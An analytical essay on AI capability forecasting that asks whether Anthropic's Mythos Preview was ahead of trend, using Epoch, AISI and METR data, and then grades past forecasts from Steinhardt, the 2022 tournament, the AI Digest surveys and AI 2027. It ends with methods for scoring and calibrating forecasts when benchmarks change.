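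Anthropic then measured how much the trend had sped up. It fitted two straight lines that met at an earlier model and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the lines met. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes for both extremes. If the lines met at Claude Opus 4.5, progress went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If they met at Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4. In the second case, only one model, Mythos Preview, came after the meeting point, which is too little data to tell a faster trend from a single jump.

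The essay's title comes from the higher ratio. Two months passed between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and 4.28 times two months is about 8.6 months of progress at the old rate. Reading the scores off Anthropic's chart gave a smaller gain of about eight points, or roughly six months' worth. Both figures include the two months of progress expected anyway. Subtracting them leaves a lead of four to six and a half months over the trend, reasonably close to Anthropic's five.

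The essay used the higher figure to derive a 50% time horizon of 87 hours, well above METR's later interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It then projected that if the horizon kept doubling every month, models would be able to complete tasks that take a person more than five years by the end of 2026. The essay considered this unlikely and predicted that Mythos Preview would turn out to be an outlier, but still gave roughly even odds that AI could automate all AI research before 2028.

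Whether the faster pace would continue depended partly on what had caused it. If earlier models had sped up the work, better models should speed it up further. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains to human research rather than to earlier models, although it couldn't publish the details. When staff claimed in the first weeks that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own, the contribution turned out on follow-up to be smaller or different.

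### One or two months ahead of everyone's trend

Tests by other organisations showed a smaller lead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first to complete every step, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in its best attempt, according to *How good is Mythos?*, so counting only finished attacks makes the progress look like a sudden jump, just as scoring only exact matches does. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later in April, finished 2 of 10 attempts, but ten attempts per model are too few to tell the two apart.

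AISI also uses shorter challenges that test one skill at a time. On these, Mythos Preview was about two months ahead of the trend, though the few data points were also compatible with no lead. No model had completed AISI's harder simulation, and AISI cautioned that its simulated networks had no active defenders. Mythos Preview scored almost exactly on trend in Microsoft's cybersecurity benchmark, CTI-REALM-50. It was also on trend in CyberGym, where it scored 83.1% against 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

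*How good is Mythos?* combined these tests. For each benchmark with enough data, it fitted a trend to the record scores before Mythos Preview and estimated how many months ahead of that trend the new model was. It repeated this on resampled data and took the median across benchmarks each time. The central estimate was 0.75 months ahead for Mythos Preview and 1.36 for GPT-5.5, with 90th percentiles of 2.6 and 4.8 months.

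These results don't support the draft's claim that the model was far ahead of all others in cybersecurity, at least not for more than a few weeks. But the analysis left out evidence that couldn't be plotted on a trend line, such as the previously unknown software flaws Anthropic said the model had found. A median across benchmarks would also hide an unusually large lead on one of them.

The post estimated the general performance score that Epoch's public method would give. It got 160.35, about one month ahead of the trend for all developers, from the benchmarks that Epoch uses and Anthropic had reported. It got 161.5, or two months ahead, after replacing the flawed SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other benchmarks. Without SWE-bench Pro, the second estimate would be 0.9 points lower. The post treated SWE-bench Pro as the more reliable coding test, but OpenAI has since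 stopped recommending it, so the lower estimate now seems safer.

SWE-bench Verified shows why one large gain is poor evidence of a jump. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, ten months ahead of the benchmark's trend. OpenAI's audit had implied a fair maximum of about 84%, so the model must have passed more than half of the problems OpenAI considered flawed. Anthropic concluded that memorization wasn't the main reason for the model's gains on the SWE-bench tests. *How good is Mythos?* finds this conclusion hard to reconcile with the audit and the long plateau in scores before Mythos Preview.

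The difference between five months and one or two comes mostly from which models were used to draw the trend. In the post's conversion to Epoch's scale, Anthropic's own score for Mythos Preview becomes 161, only 1.6 months ahead of the line for all developers. Anthropic's line included only its own models, which had fallen behind. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists index scores of 156 for Opus 4.6 and 160 for an OpenAI model released a month later. Part of Anthropic's apparent jump was therefore the company catching up with other developers.

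The size of the lead also depends on which date is used for Mythos Preview. The post dates every other model by its general release but Mythos Preview by its system card, because it had no general release. The public first got a model of this class two months later, with Fable 5, and a lead of one or two months disappears if that date is used. Anthropic had been using an early version internally since 24 February, six weeks before the system card, so the lead would be longer in a forecast about what exists inside the laboratories.

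Gary Marcus also thought Mythos Preview was near the trend. Naam had reached a similar result by using a Claude model to help convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale, though *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found at least one score in his chart that didn't match the public figure.

The forecaster's question about a model "at least three months ahead of the trend" would resolve yes against Anthropic's own trend and probably no against the trend for all developers. A 31% forecast can't be scored until someone specifies which trend was meant.

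### A single step or a faster trend

Mythos 5, which Anthropic announced on 9 June, was the first good test of whether Anthropic's own pace had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 puts Mythos 5 at 161.29 on the AECI, with a 95% interval of 157.32 to 165.39. The highest score for any version of Mythos Preview was 158.91. Starting from that score, the table shows what each reading would have predicted for 63 days later.

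| Reading of Mythos Preview | Predicted change | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| One-time step, then the old slope of 13.6 a year | +2.3 | 161.3 |
| Faster trend of 28.8 a year | +5.0 | 163.9 |
| Faster trend of 67.4 a year | +11.6 | 170.5 |
| Outlier, then back to the old line | −3.5 | 155.5 |
| Measured | +2.4 | 161.3 |

The result almost exactly matches the forecast for a one-time step, but the interval is eight points wide, so the closeness of the match is partly luck. The forecasts for the fastest trend and for a return to the old line fall outside the interval, while the forecast for a trend of 28.8 points a year falls inside it. Anthropic's conclusion that the result is inconsistent with compounding acceleration is therefore somewhat stronger than this one comparison supports. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a "roughly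 on-trend" advance, but it couldn't set an upper limit on what the model could do.

Later releases were also more consistent with a one-time step. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the September models' AECI score was right on the Mythos-era trend. Progress in cybersecurity doesn't seem to have sped up either. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's cyber tests, and Anthropic reported that the 5.1 models matched or exceeded Mythos 5.

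The step may have come from model size, since the smaller Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 stayed on the old line while the Mythos models were above it. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used a reduced set of 11 evaluations, on which Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its extra size and adds that Anthropic probably evaluated it after a longer delay than other models. A general research advance would presumably have improved Opus 4.7 as well, unless it came too late for that model's training. If size is the explanation, the most useful part of the leaked draft was its mention of a larger and more expensive tier, because that implied a gain Anthropic could make once but not repeat every two months.

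The gap between the tiers didn't last long. In July, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, but the two were less than a point apart in Epoch's September data.

Epoch's scores for Fable 5 are the best public check on the Mythos class, because Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5. Its safeguards pass some requests about cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8, which could lower its score a little. Fable 5 scored 162.5, and Epoch's trend for reasoning models was at about 162.0 on the day it came out, so the model was about two weeks ahead. Epoch included Fable 5 when fitting the trend, which makes the model look slightly closer to the trend than it otherwise would. Fable 5.1, at about 166 in September, was still close to the trend.

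Fable 5.2 doesn't fit this pattern. In November it was about six points above Epoch's trend line for all developers, a larger lead than any public estimate gave Mythos Preview in April. The same test will apply to it, namely whether the next models stay about six points above the old line or move further from it.

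## Where past forecasts were too high or too low

The test for Fable 5.2 is still to come, but many older forecasts already have outcomes to compare them with.

A percentage point means more near the top of a benchmark than in the middle, and log-odds correct for this:

error = ln(result / (1 − result)) − ln(forecast / (1 − forecast))

A positive error means progress was faster than forecast. If a benchmark follows Epoch AI's formula, dividing the error by the benchmark's slope gives the error in points on the capability index. With a slope of 0.1, an error of +1 is ten points, or almost nine months of progress at 14 points a year.

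### Steinhardt's MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. For 2022, they expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems for strong high-school students, and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual best scores were 50.3% and 68%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The errors were +1.94 and +0.47 in log-odds, and both results were far into the tails of the forecasts. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on a test of recognising images altered to fool the model.

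The size and direction of the MATH error depended on a single day. Minerva, which scored 50.3%, came out on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high, with an error of about −0.7.

The forecasters' distributions were still too narrow. Hypermind's interface limited how wide they could be, but that doesn't explain the MATH result. Eli Lifland, who took part, hadn't reached the limit on that question and thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without it. Steinhardt also paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without such limits. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

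In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which he reviewed in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The record on MATH was 69.6%, at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The record on MMLU was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. These are good results, but two questions can't establish calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see both outcomes land this close to the middle only about one time in ten. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%.

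Steinhardt had also listed where he expected the gains on MATH to come from. The items added up to about 14 points, which would have taken the record to 64%. The actual record was higher than that but still below his median forecast, so he must have allowed for improvements he hadn't listed. Afterwards he attributed the largest part of the gain, about 8 points, to training the model on its own step-by-step solutions. He had considered better step-by-step reasoning, but probably not as a change to training. He had also forgotten that a larger model would be trained on more data, and that a new model could be worse than the old record-holder in some respects.

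### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters, generalists with strong track records, and 80 experts, by Williams's count. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

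| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The probability given to one exact outcome depends on how finely the question divides the possible scores, so a low probability isn't necessarily a mistake. Comparing the groups is more informative. If the four questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But better language models were behind all four results, and if the four were a single surprise, the ratio would be closer to 3 to 1.

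The experts' advantage didn't extend to the tournament as a whole. Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat an algorithm that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple algorithms, so this result may not carry over to AI benchmarks.

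Participants also seem to have badly underestimated the cost of the largest training runs. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper pointed out in Planned Obsolescence that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. The experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. That covers much more than one training run, but it makes the forecasts look far too low.

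Cotra herself expected a run costing over $1 billion by 2025. Without disclosed budgets, nobody outside the companies can score that forecast with confidence.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The largest set of one-year forecasts comes from an AI Digest survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, counted 421 respondents after filtering, who came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

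Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025. OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

| Benchmark | Record given at the start | Median forecast | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
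| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |

RE-Bench scores can exceed 1, so they have no log-odds on the usual scale. If they were scaled by the benchmark's theoretical maximum of about 1.82, the error would be +0.07. The mean error on the other four benchmarks is +0.27. With a slope of 0.1, that is 2.7 index points, or about ten weeks of progress.

This is very weak evidence of a bias. The four errors vary so much that the standard error of their mean is 0.34, larger than the mean itself. Leaving out Cybench would lower the mean to +0.02, and leaving out SWE-bench Verified would raise it to +0.54.

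The standard error of 0.34 is valid only if the four errors are independent. They probably aren't, since a new training method can raise scores on all four benchmarks in the same year. An error shared by all four wouldn't show up in the differences between them. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the four questions would carry as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and the standard error would be about 0.76. More respondents wouldn't help, because all 421 were forecasting the same year.

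#### Starting values and late corrections

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which made some of the starting values outdated. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 71.7%, and the record on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%. The organisers updated the starting values several weeks after the survey opened, but some respondents had already answered, and their explanations show that they started from 55% on SWE-bench Verified.

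The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because of when respondents submitted their forecasts. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, o3 had already exceeded the median of the early forecasts before 2025 began. Epoch AI puts the early median about 30 points below the final result and the later median about 10 points above it, which are errors of roughly +1.7 and −0.4 in log-odds. The combined median of 40% happened to fall between these two medians, close to the result, but a different mix of early and late respondents would have produced a visible error.

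The o3 score wasn't quite comparable with the final result either. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, while the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

After Epoch AI published its analysis, OSWorld's result changed from 66.3% to 72.6%, which alone raised the mean error from +0.19 to +0.27. OSWorld's tasks also change over time, and a major update in July 2025 altered most of them, so respondents had forecast scores on a somewhat different test. Respondents seem to have been too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's later audit implied that the highest score a model could fairly reach was about 84%, below the respondents' median forecast.

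#### Risk levels

Survey respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The table gives the median probability for each increase.

| Risk | Change in level | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
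| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None |

The persuasion question has no outcome because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. The median probabilities for the other three questions add up to about 1.6 expected increases, but all three increases happened. The medians' Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. If OpenAI had kept the persuasion category and left its level unchanged, the medians would have scored 0.233, slightly better than answering 50%.

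The largest error concerned chemical and biological weapons. Many respondents doubted that models could devise truly novel threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's definition also covered meaningful help to people with only basic training, and models provided it sooner than respondents expected.

#### Revenue and public concern

Respondents expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the year-end total at about $6.4 billion. The error can be divided into two parts:

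30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) = 1.36 × 1.40

The median forecast was too low partly because its starting figure was out of date and partly because it implied 3.4-fold growth, while revenue grew 4.75-fold. By this calculation the two factors contributed about equally, although Epoch AI emphasises the unexpectedly fast growth. Applying the same 3.4-fold growth to the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, still well short of actual revenue.

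By contrast, the respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The result was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4% the year before. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents chose a small round number.

#### Interval coverage

Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these intervals contained the result, but with only five outcomes, the close match could be luck. Coverage ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. For revenue, only 58% of the intervals contained the result.

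### Cotra and the AI 2027 team grade themselves

Cotra took the survey on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced, and finished third. In her review for Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also expected somewhat more public concern than there was. Her largest error was her revenue forecast of about $17 billion.

She had misread the question as asking for the year's total revenue, which did come close to $17 billion. But she had probably made her forecast by multiplying the survey's starting figure, so the misreading hadn't mattered much. With the corrected starting figure, she considers her forecast only somewhat too low.

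The scenario *AI 2027* generally predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, nine months of the scenario would take about 14 months. In July 2026, the group put the figure closer to 75%.

The average hides large differences. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation was predicted to reach $500 billion in June and did so in October. But its annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

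Two of the comparisons depend on which version of the prediction one uses:

- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace on the graph that the group had published with the scenario. That graph contained an error. Compared with a central path from the group's own model, the pace was 104%.
- The speed-up of AI research from AI tools was behind schedule mainly because the group had lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was close to what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

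The 65% is an average over categories, which the group chose so that compute wouldn't dominate. Averaging the 15 individual predictions, seven of which concern compute, gives 75%. Because a scenario doesn't include probabilities, this exercise measures speed and can't show whether its authors were calibrated.

### Results so far for 2026

The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, asking about benchmarks, revenue, research speed-up and public opinion. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* set a deadline of 25 January. The survey's forecasts can't be given final scores until the year ends, but several other forecasts for 2026 already look too low.

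The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. (Naam gives 4 hours for the same model, which would be above all three medians.)

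The panel's starting figure of 1.5 hours was already out of date, since METR had tested Mythos Preview in March. The panel's choice of trend lowered the forecast further. Its forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate in METR's original paper. From the same starting figure, a doubling time of 118 days would have given 6.7 hours. Starting from Mythos Preview's score, even the seven-month rate gives more than 7 hours.

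The experts' answers to another question implied even slower progress. Their median date for reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, although extending their own year-end forecast at the same rate would give autumn 2027. The superforecasters' median date was 2028.

An earlier survey of the same panel also produced forecasts that were too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed.

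The test had only 15 problems, though, so a score of 33% means five correct answers. A reader pointed out that the previous four leaders had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. A model with a true success rate of 20% would get five or more right about one time in six. The question also resolves on the best score by any model, which favors lucky results.

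Cotra's forecasts from January 2026 have mostly been too low. Besides the time horizon she revised in March, she forecast a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and combined annualized revenue of $110 billion for December. Astra matched that index score in September, and Fable 5.2 passed it in November. The reported revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $110 billion by the end of September.

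She also named ten tasks, five that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five with a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she scored them as of 13 August with help from two AI models:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Done: finish a Pokémon game | Not done: match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 |
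| Logistics | Unclear: organise a child's birthday party | Far off: organise a wedding for 100 guests |
| Video | Close: a coherent four-minute video | Not done: a film of festival standard |
| Game design | Probably done: a basic visual novel | Not done: a game as good as a named classic |
| Mathematics | Done: the hardest Olympiad problem | Ambiguous: a paper for a top journal |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of completed tasks alone suggests a smaller difference. Her probabilities implied five completed tasks by December, or about three by mid-August at a steady rate, and three or four had been completed by then. She also notes that she chose easily specified tasks, which tends to favour AI.

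### Explanations for the errors

Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated climate technology, which is evidence against the popular explanation that people underestimate AI progress because they can't imagine exponential growth. If that were the reason, they should underestimate other fast-changing technologies too. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Participants also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

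Another explanation is that AI does better on tests than in the real world, so forecasters underestimate benchmarks and overestimate everything else. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing hardware and the number of research papers. Across the 69 resolved questions, these errors cancelled out, leaving no overall bias. Prieto doubted that every non-benchmark measure was relevant to AI, since one tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

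Revenue no longer fits the pattern. Respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated it by almost half but came close on most benchmarks, and Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too low again. Public concern still fits, because respondents overestimated it. Distinguishing only between tests and the real world is therefore too coarse, since customers can start paying for AI long before most people consider it a national problem.

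The type of task may matter more to forecast errors. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach various milestones. According to Cotra and Piper, progress was faster than the experts expected in language and programming and slower in games and robotics. When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, experts thought that some language tasks, such as writing a high-school history essay, were years away. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do them within months. Cotra's results for 2026 are similar, as mathematics is well ahead of her forecasts and the wedding task is still far off.

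Superforecasters' caution explains part of the forecasting record up to 2022, but not since. In the tournament, they gave the AI outcomes less than half the probability that experts did. On the 2026 panel, they forecast slightly longer time horizons for the end of the year than experts did, and expected the eight-hour mark to be reached two years sooner. Expertise didn't reliably help before 2026. In 2021, Steinhardt thought Hypermind's forecast for MATH was surprisingly high, but it turned out to be far too low.

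Many of the largest errors come from sudden jumps in performance, which tend to make earlier forecasts too low. Minerva raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50%, and o3 raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. In the first round of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, only about five points above what Minerva had just achieved.

If forecasters overreact to jumps, the forecasts they make afterward should be too high. That happened with FrontierMath after o3, and Epoch AI's analyst admits to the same mistake, having expected a score clearly above 50%. The *AI 2027* scenario, written a few months after o3, also predicted faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than occurred. But overreaction explains at most part of the error, because Cotra made her 2025 forecasts before o3 and was still too high on most benchmarks, and she was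 too low in January 2026, shortly after Opus 4.5 had set a record.

Whether forecasts look too high or too low also depends on who made them. The AI Digest's respondents expected unusually fast progress and were about right on benchmarks in 2025, while the institute's broader expert panel was too low on both of its early tests. This suggests that a typical expert would have underestimated benchmarks in 2025 as well. Within the AI Digest survey, however, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored only slightly better than those who expected it by then, and the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). A forecaster's expected date for human-level AI is therefore a poor guide to how well they will predict next year's scores.

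## Calibrating forecasts when the test may change

Forecasters can use their past errors to improve later forecasts, but only if their scoring rewards honest answers and they can tell a real bias from bad luck.

### Scoring intervals, quantiles and probabilities

The simplest check on a set of 80% intervals is coverage, the share that contained the outcome. Five questions are far too few to measure this. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the outcome only 60% of the time still has a one-in-three chance of getting at least four out of five. On 50 independent questions, that forecaster would get about 30 and a calibrated one about 40, which is usually enough of a difference to tell them apart.

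Coverage also takes no account of width. A forecaster could reach 80% with absurdly wide intervals on four questions and an absurdly narrow one on the fifth. Pinball loss prevents this by scoring each quantile. For an outcome y and a forecast q of the quantile at level τ (0.9 for the 90th percentile),

loss = τ × (y − q) if y is at least q

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

The table scores two invented forecasts against an outcome of 82, which was the Cybench result for 2025.

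| Quantile | Narrow forecast | Loss | Wide forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 45 | 3.7 | 40 | 4.2 |
| Median | 62 | 10.0 | 62 | 10.0 |
| 90th percentile | 75 | 6.3 | 88 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 20.0 | | 14.8 |

The medians are the same, and nearly all of the difference comes from the 90th percentile, where the narrow forecast put too little probability above 75. But if the outcome had been 62, the wide forecast would have lost more points (4.8) than the narrow one (3.0).

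For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, which squares each error. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) lists it among the proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best by stating what they believe. If someone believes an event has probability b and states p, the expected score is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

which is lowest when p equals b. With a belief of 70%, stating 70% costs 0.21 on average and stating 100% costs 0.30. A score based on the plain gap instead of its square would reverse this, with 0.42 for the honest answer and 0.30 for the exaggerated one.

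Proper scores still depend a lot on luck. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that if two people's forecasts typically differ by δ, the gap between their average Brier scores over N questions has a standard deviation of up to δ/√N. If δ is 0.2 and one of them always states the true probability, her expected lead is δ², or 0.04. The standard deviation can be 0.063 over ten questions, which is larger than the lead, and is at most 0.02 over 100 questions, which is half the lead. The paper's author won a contest on the 64 matches of a football World Cup by a margin of 0.002, which is no evidence that the winner was more skilled than the runner-up.

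### Ranges too narrow to be right

Overconfidence can show up before any question resolves. In November 2024, the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website about 30 questions in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024). Half asked for the probability of an event, and half for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. He offered to email respondents every January from 2026 to 2030 to show them their predictions and how they had held up.

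Three months later, it was too early to grade the answers, so Carlini (2025) examined their spread in *AI forecasting retrospective*. One question asked what percentage of the other participants in a well-known programming contest the best off-the-shelf AI system would have beaten by 2027. Forecasters could give a 90% range as wide as 0 to 100, but their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer lies inside more than half of them. At least half of the ranges must therefore miss the correct answer.

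Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question. One question alone would be weak evidence, because a group could make up for it by doing better than 90% on others. He sees the overconfidence both in people who expect human-level AI soon and in people who think language models will never be useful. His respondents were volunteers from among his readers, so the size of the effect may differ in other groups.

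### Writing a question that survives a new test

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) went through decades of old forecasts and found many that nobody could score. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check against later data. For a 1967 forecast of the US population aged 14 and over in 2000, researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them started at age 15.

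AI benchmarks can have the same problem within a year. The 2025 survey's median forecast for RE-Bench looked excellent, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that the result it was compared with came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and that newer models might have done better. The tasks have different maximum scores, so dropping two of them could change the highest possible average from 1.82 to anywhere between 1.54 and 2.03.

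A question that guards against this has to name the task version, the harness, the evaluator and a fallback rule. For example:

> What is the highest ARC-AGI-3 score that ARC Prize will have measured and published by 30 June 2027, using the tasks and the Standard harness in use on 1 December 2026? If ARC Prize changes either one and publishes scores for at least three models under both versions, later scores count after conversion to the old version using those models. Otherwise, only scores published before the change count.

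Naming the harness matters because Astra's best score was 37 points higher with the other one. Naming the evaluator excludes developers' own results, which may come from different settings. The date in the question fixes the version even if ARC Prize never gives it a version number.

The fallback rule needs the most care because every option has a drawback. Using the last score before the change makes the outcome too low if the models kept improving. Cancelling the question would tend to spare forecasters who guessed too low from a bad score. Owners tend to replace a benchmark when models approach its maximum score, so the cancelled questions would mostly be those where progress was fast. Resolving on the successor, as Manifold's FrontierMath question did, mixes a forecast of the models with a forecast of the new test.

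It helps to estimate the probability of a test change separately from the score expected on each version. Suppose a forecaster expects a score near 85% on the present version and near 50% on a harder successor, with a 30% chance of a switch. If the question resolves on whichever version is then current, the forecast should have two peaks, one near each score. A single median with an even margin around it would put most of the probability on scores between the peaks, which the forecaster considers unlikely.

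### Linking an old test to a new one

To convert scores between versions, one needs models that took both. With several such models, one can fit

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

and then leave out each model in turn to see how well the others predict it. With only one linking model, b has to be assumed.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how much can depend on that assumption. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on the old problems and 20% on the corrected ones, a rise of 0.51 in log-odds. Adding the same amount to GPT-5.5 Pro's old score of 39.6% gives 52%. Another reasonable method is to divide old scores by 62%, roughly the highest score a perfect solver could have earned with the faulty problems included. This gives 21% for GPT-5 Pro, very close to its actual score, but 64% for GPT-5.5 Pro. The two methods nearly agree for the weaker model, which was used to link the tests, but differ by 12 points for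 the stronger one. Such a link is therefore reliable only for models close in ability to those used to make it. Evaluators can prevent most of this problem by running two or three of the best current models on both versions before retiring the old one.

Leaked answers distort a link too. If the linking models memorized part of the old test, the new one will look harder than it is.

Linking results across different kinds of task is riskier still. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon on large, easily checked software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of about four. This fivefold difference is 2.3 doublings, or nine months of progress if horizons double every 118 days. On tasks picked at random from work inside AI companies, the horizon is shorter than on METR's suite,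 so a forecast based on that suite would need to be lowered instead of raised.

### Adding measurement error

A forecast of a published score has to allow for two errors, one in predicting the model and one in measuring it. If they are independent, their variances add. A forecaster might be uncertain about next year's true time horizon with a standard deviation of 1.0 doublings, and expect METR's measurement to add 0.5:

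√(1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.12 doublings

The 80% interval then extends a factor of 2.7 either side of the median instead of 2.4. That is a small change, but measurement error near the end of METR's suite has been larger than this example assumes. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered 3.6 doublings, or roughly a standard deviation of 0.9. Combining this with the standard deviation of 1.0 gives about 1.4 doublings, which widens the 80% interval to a factor of 3.4 either side of the median. An error that affects the starting value and the outcome equally, such as human times that are all too long, cancels out and shouldn't be added.

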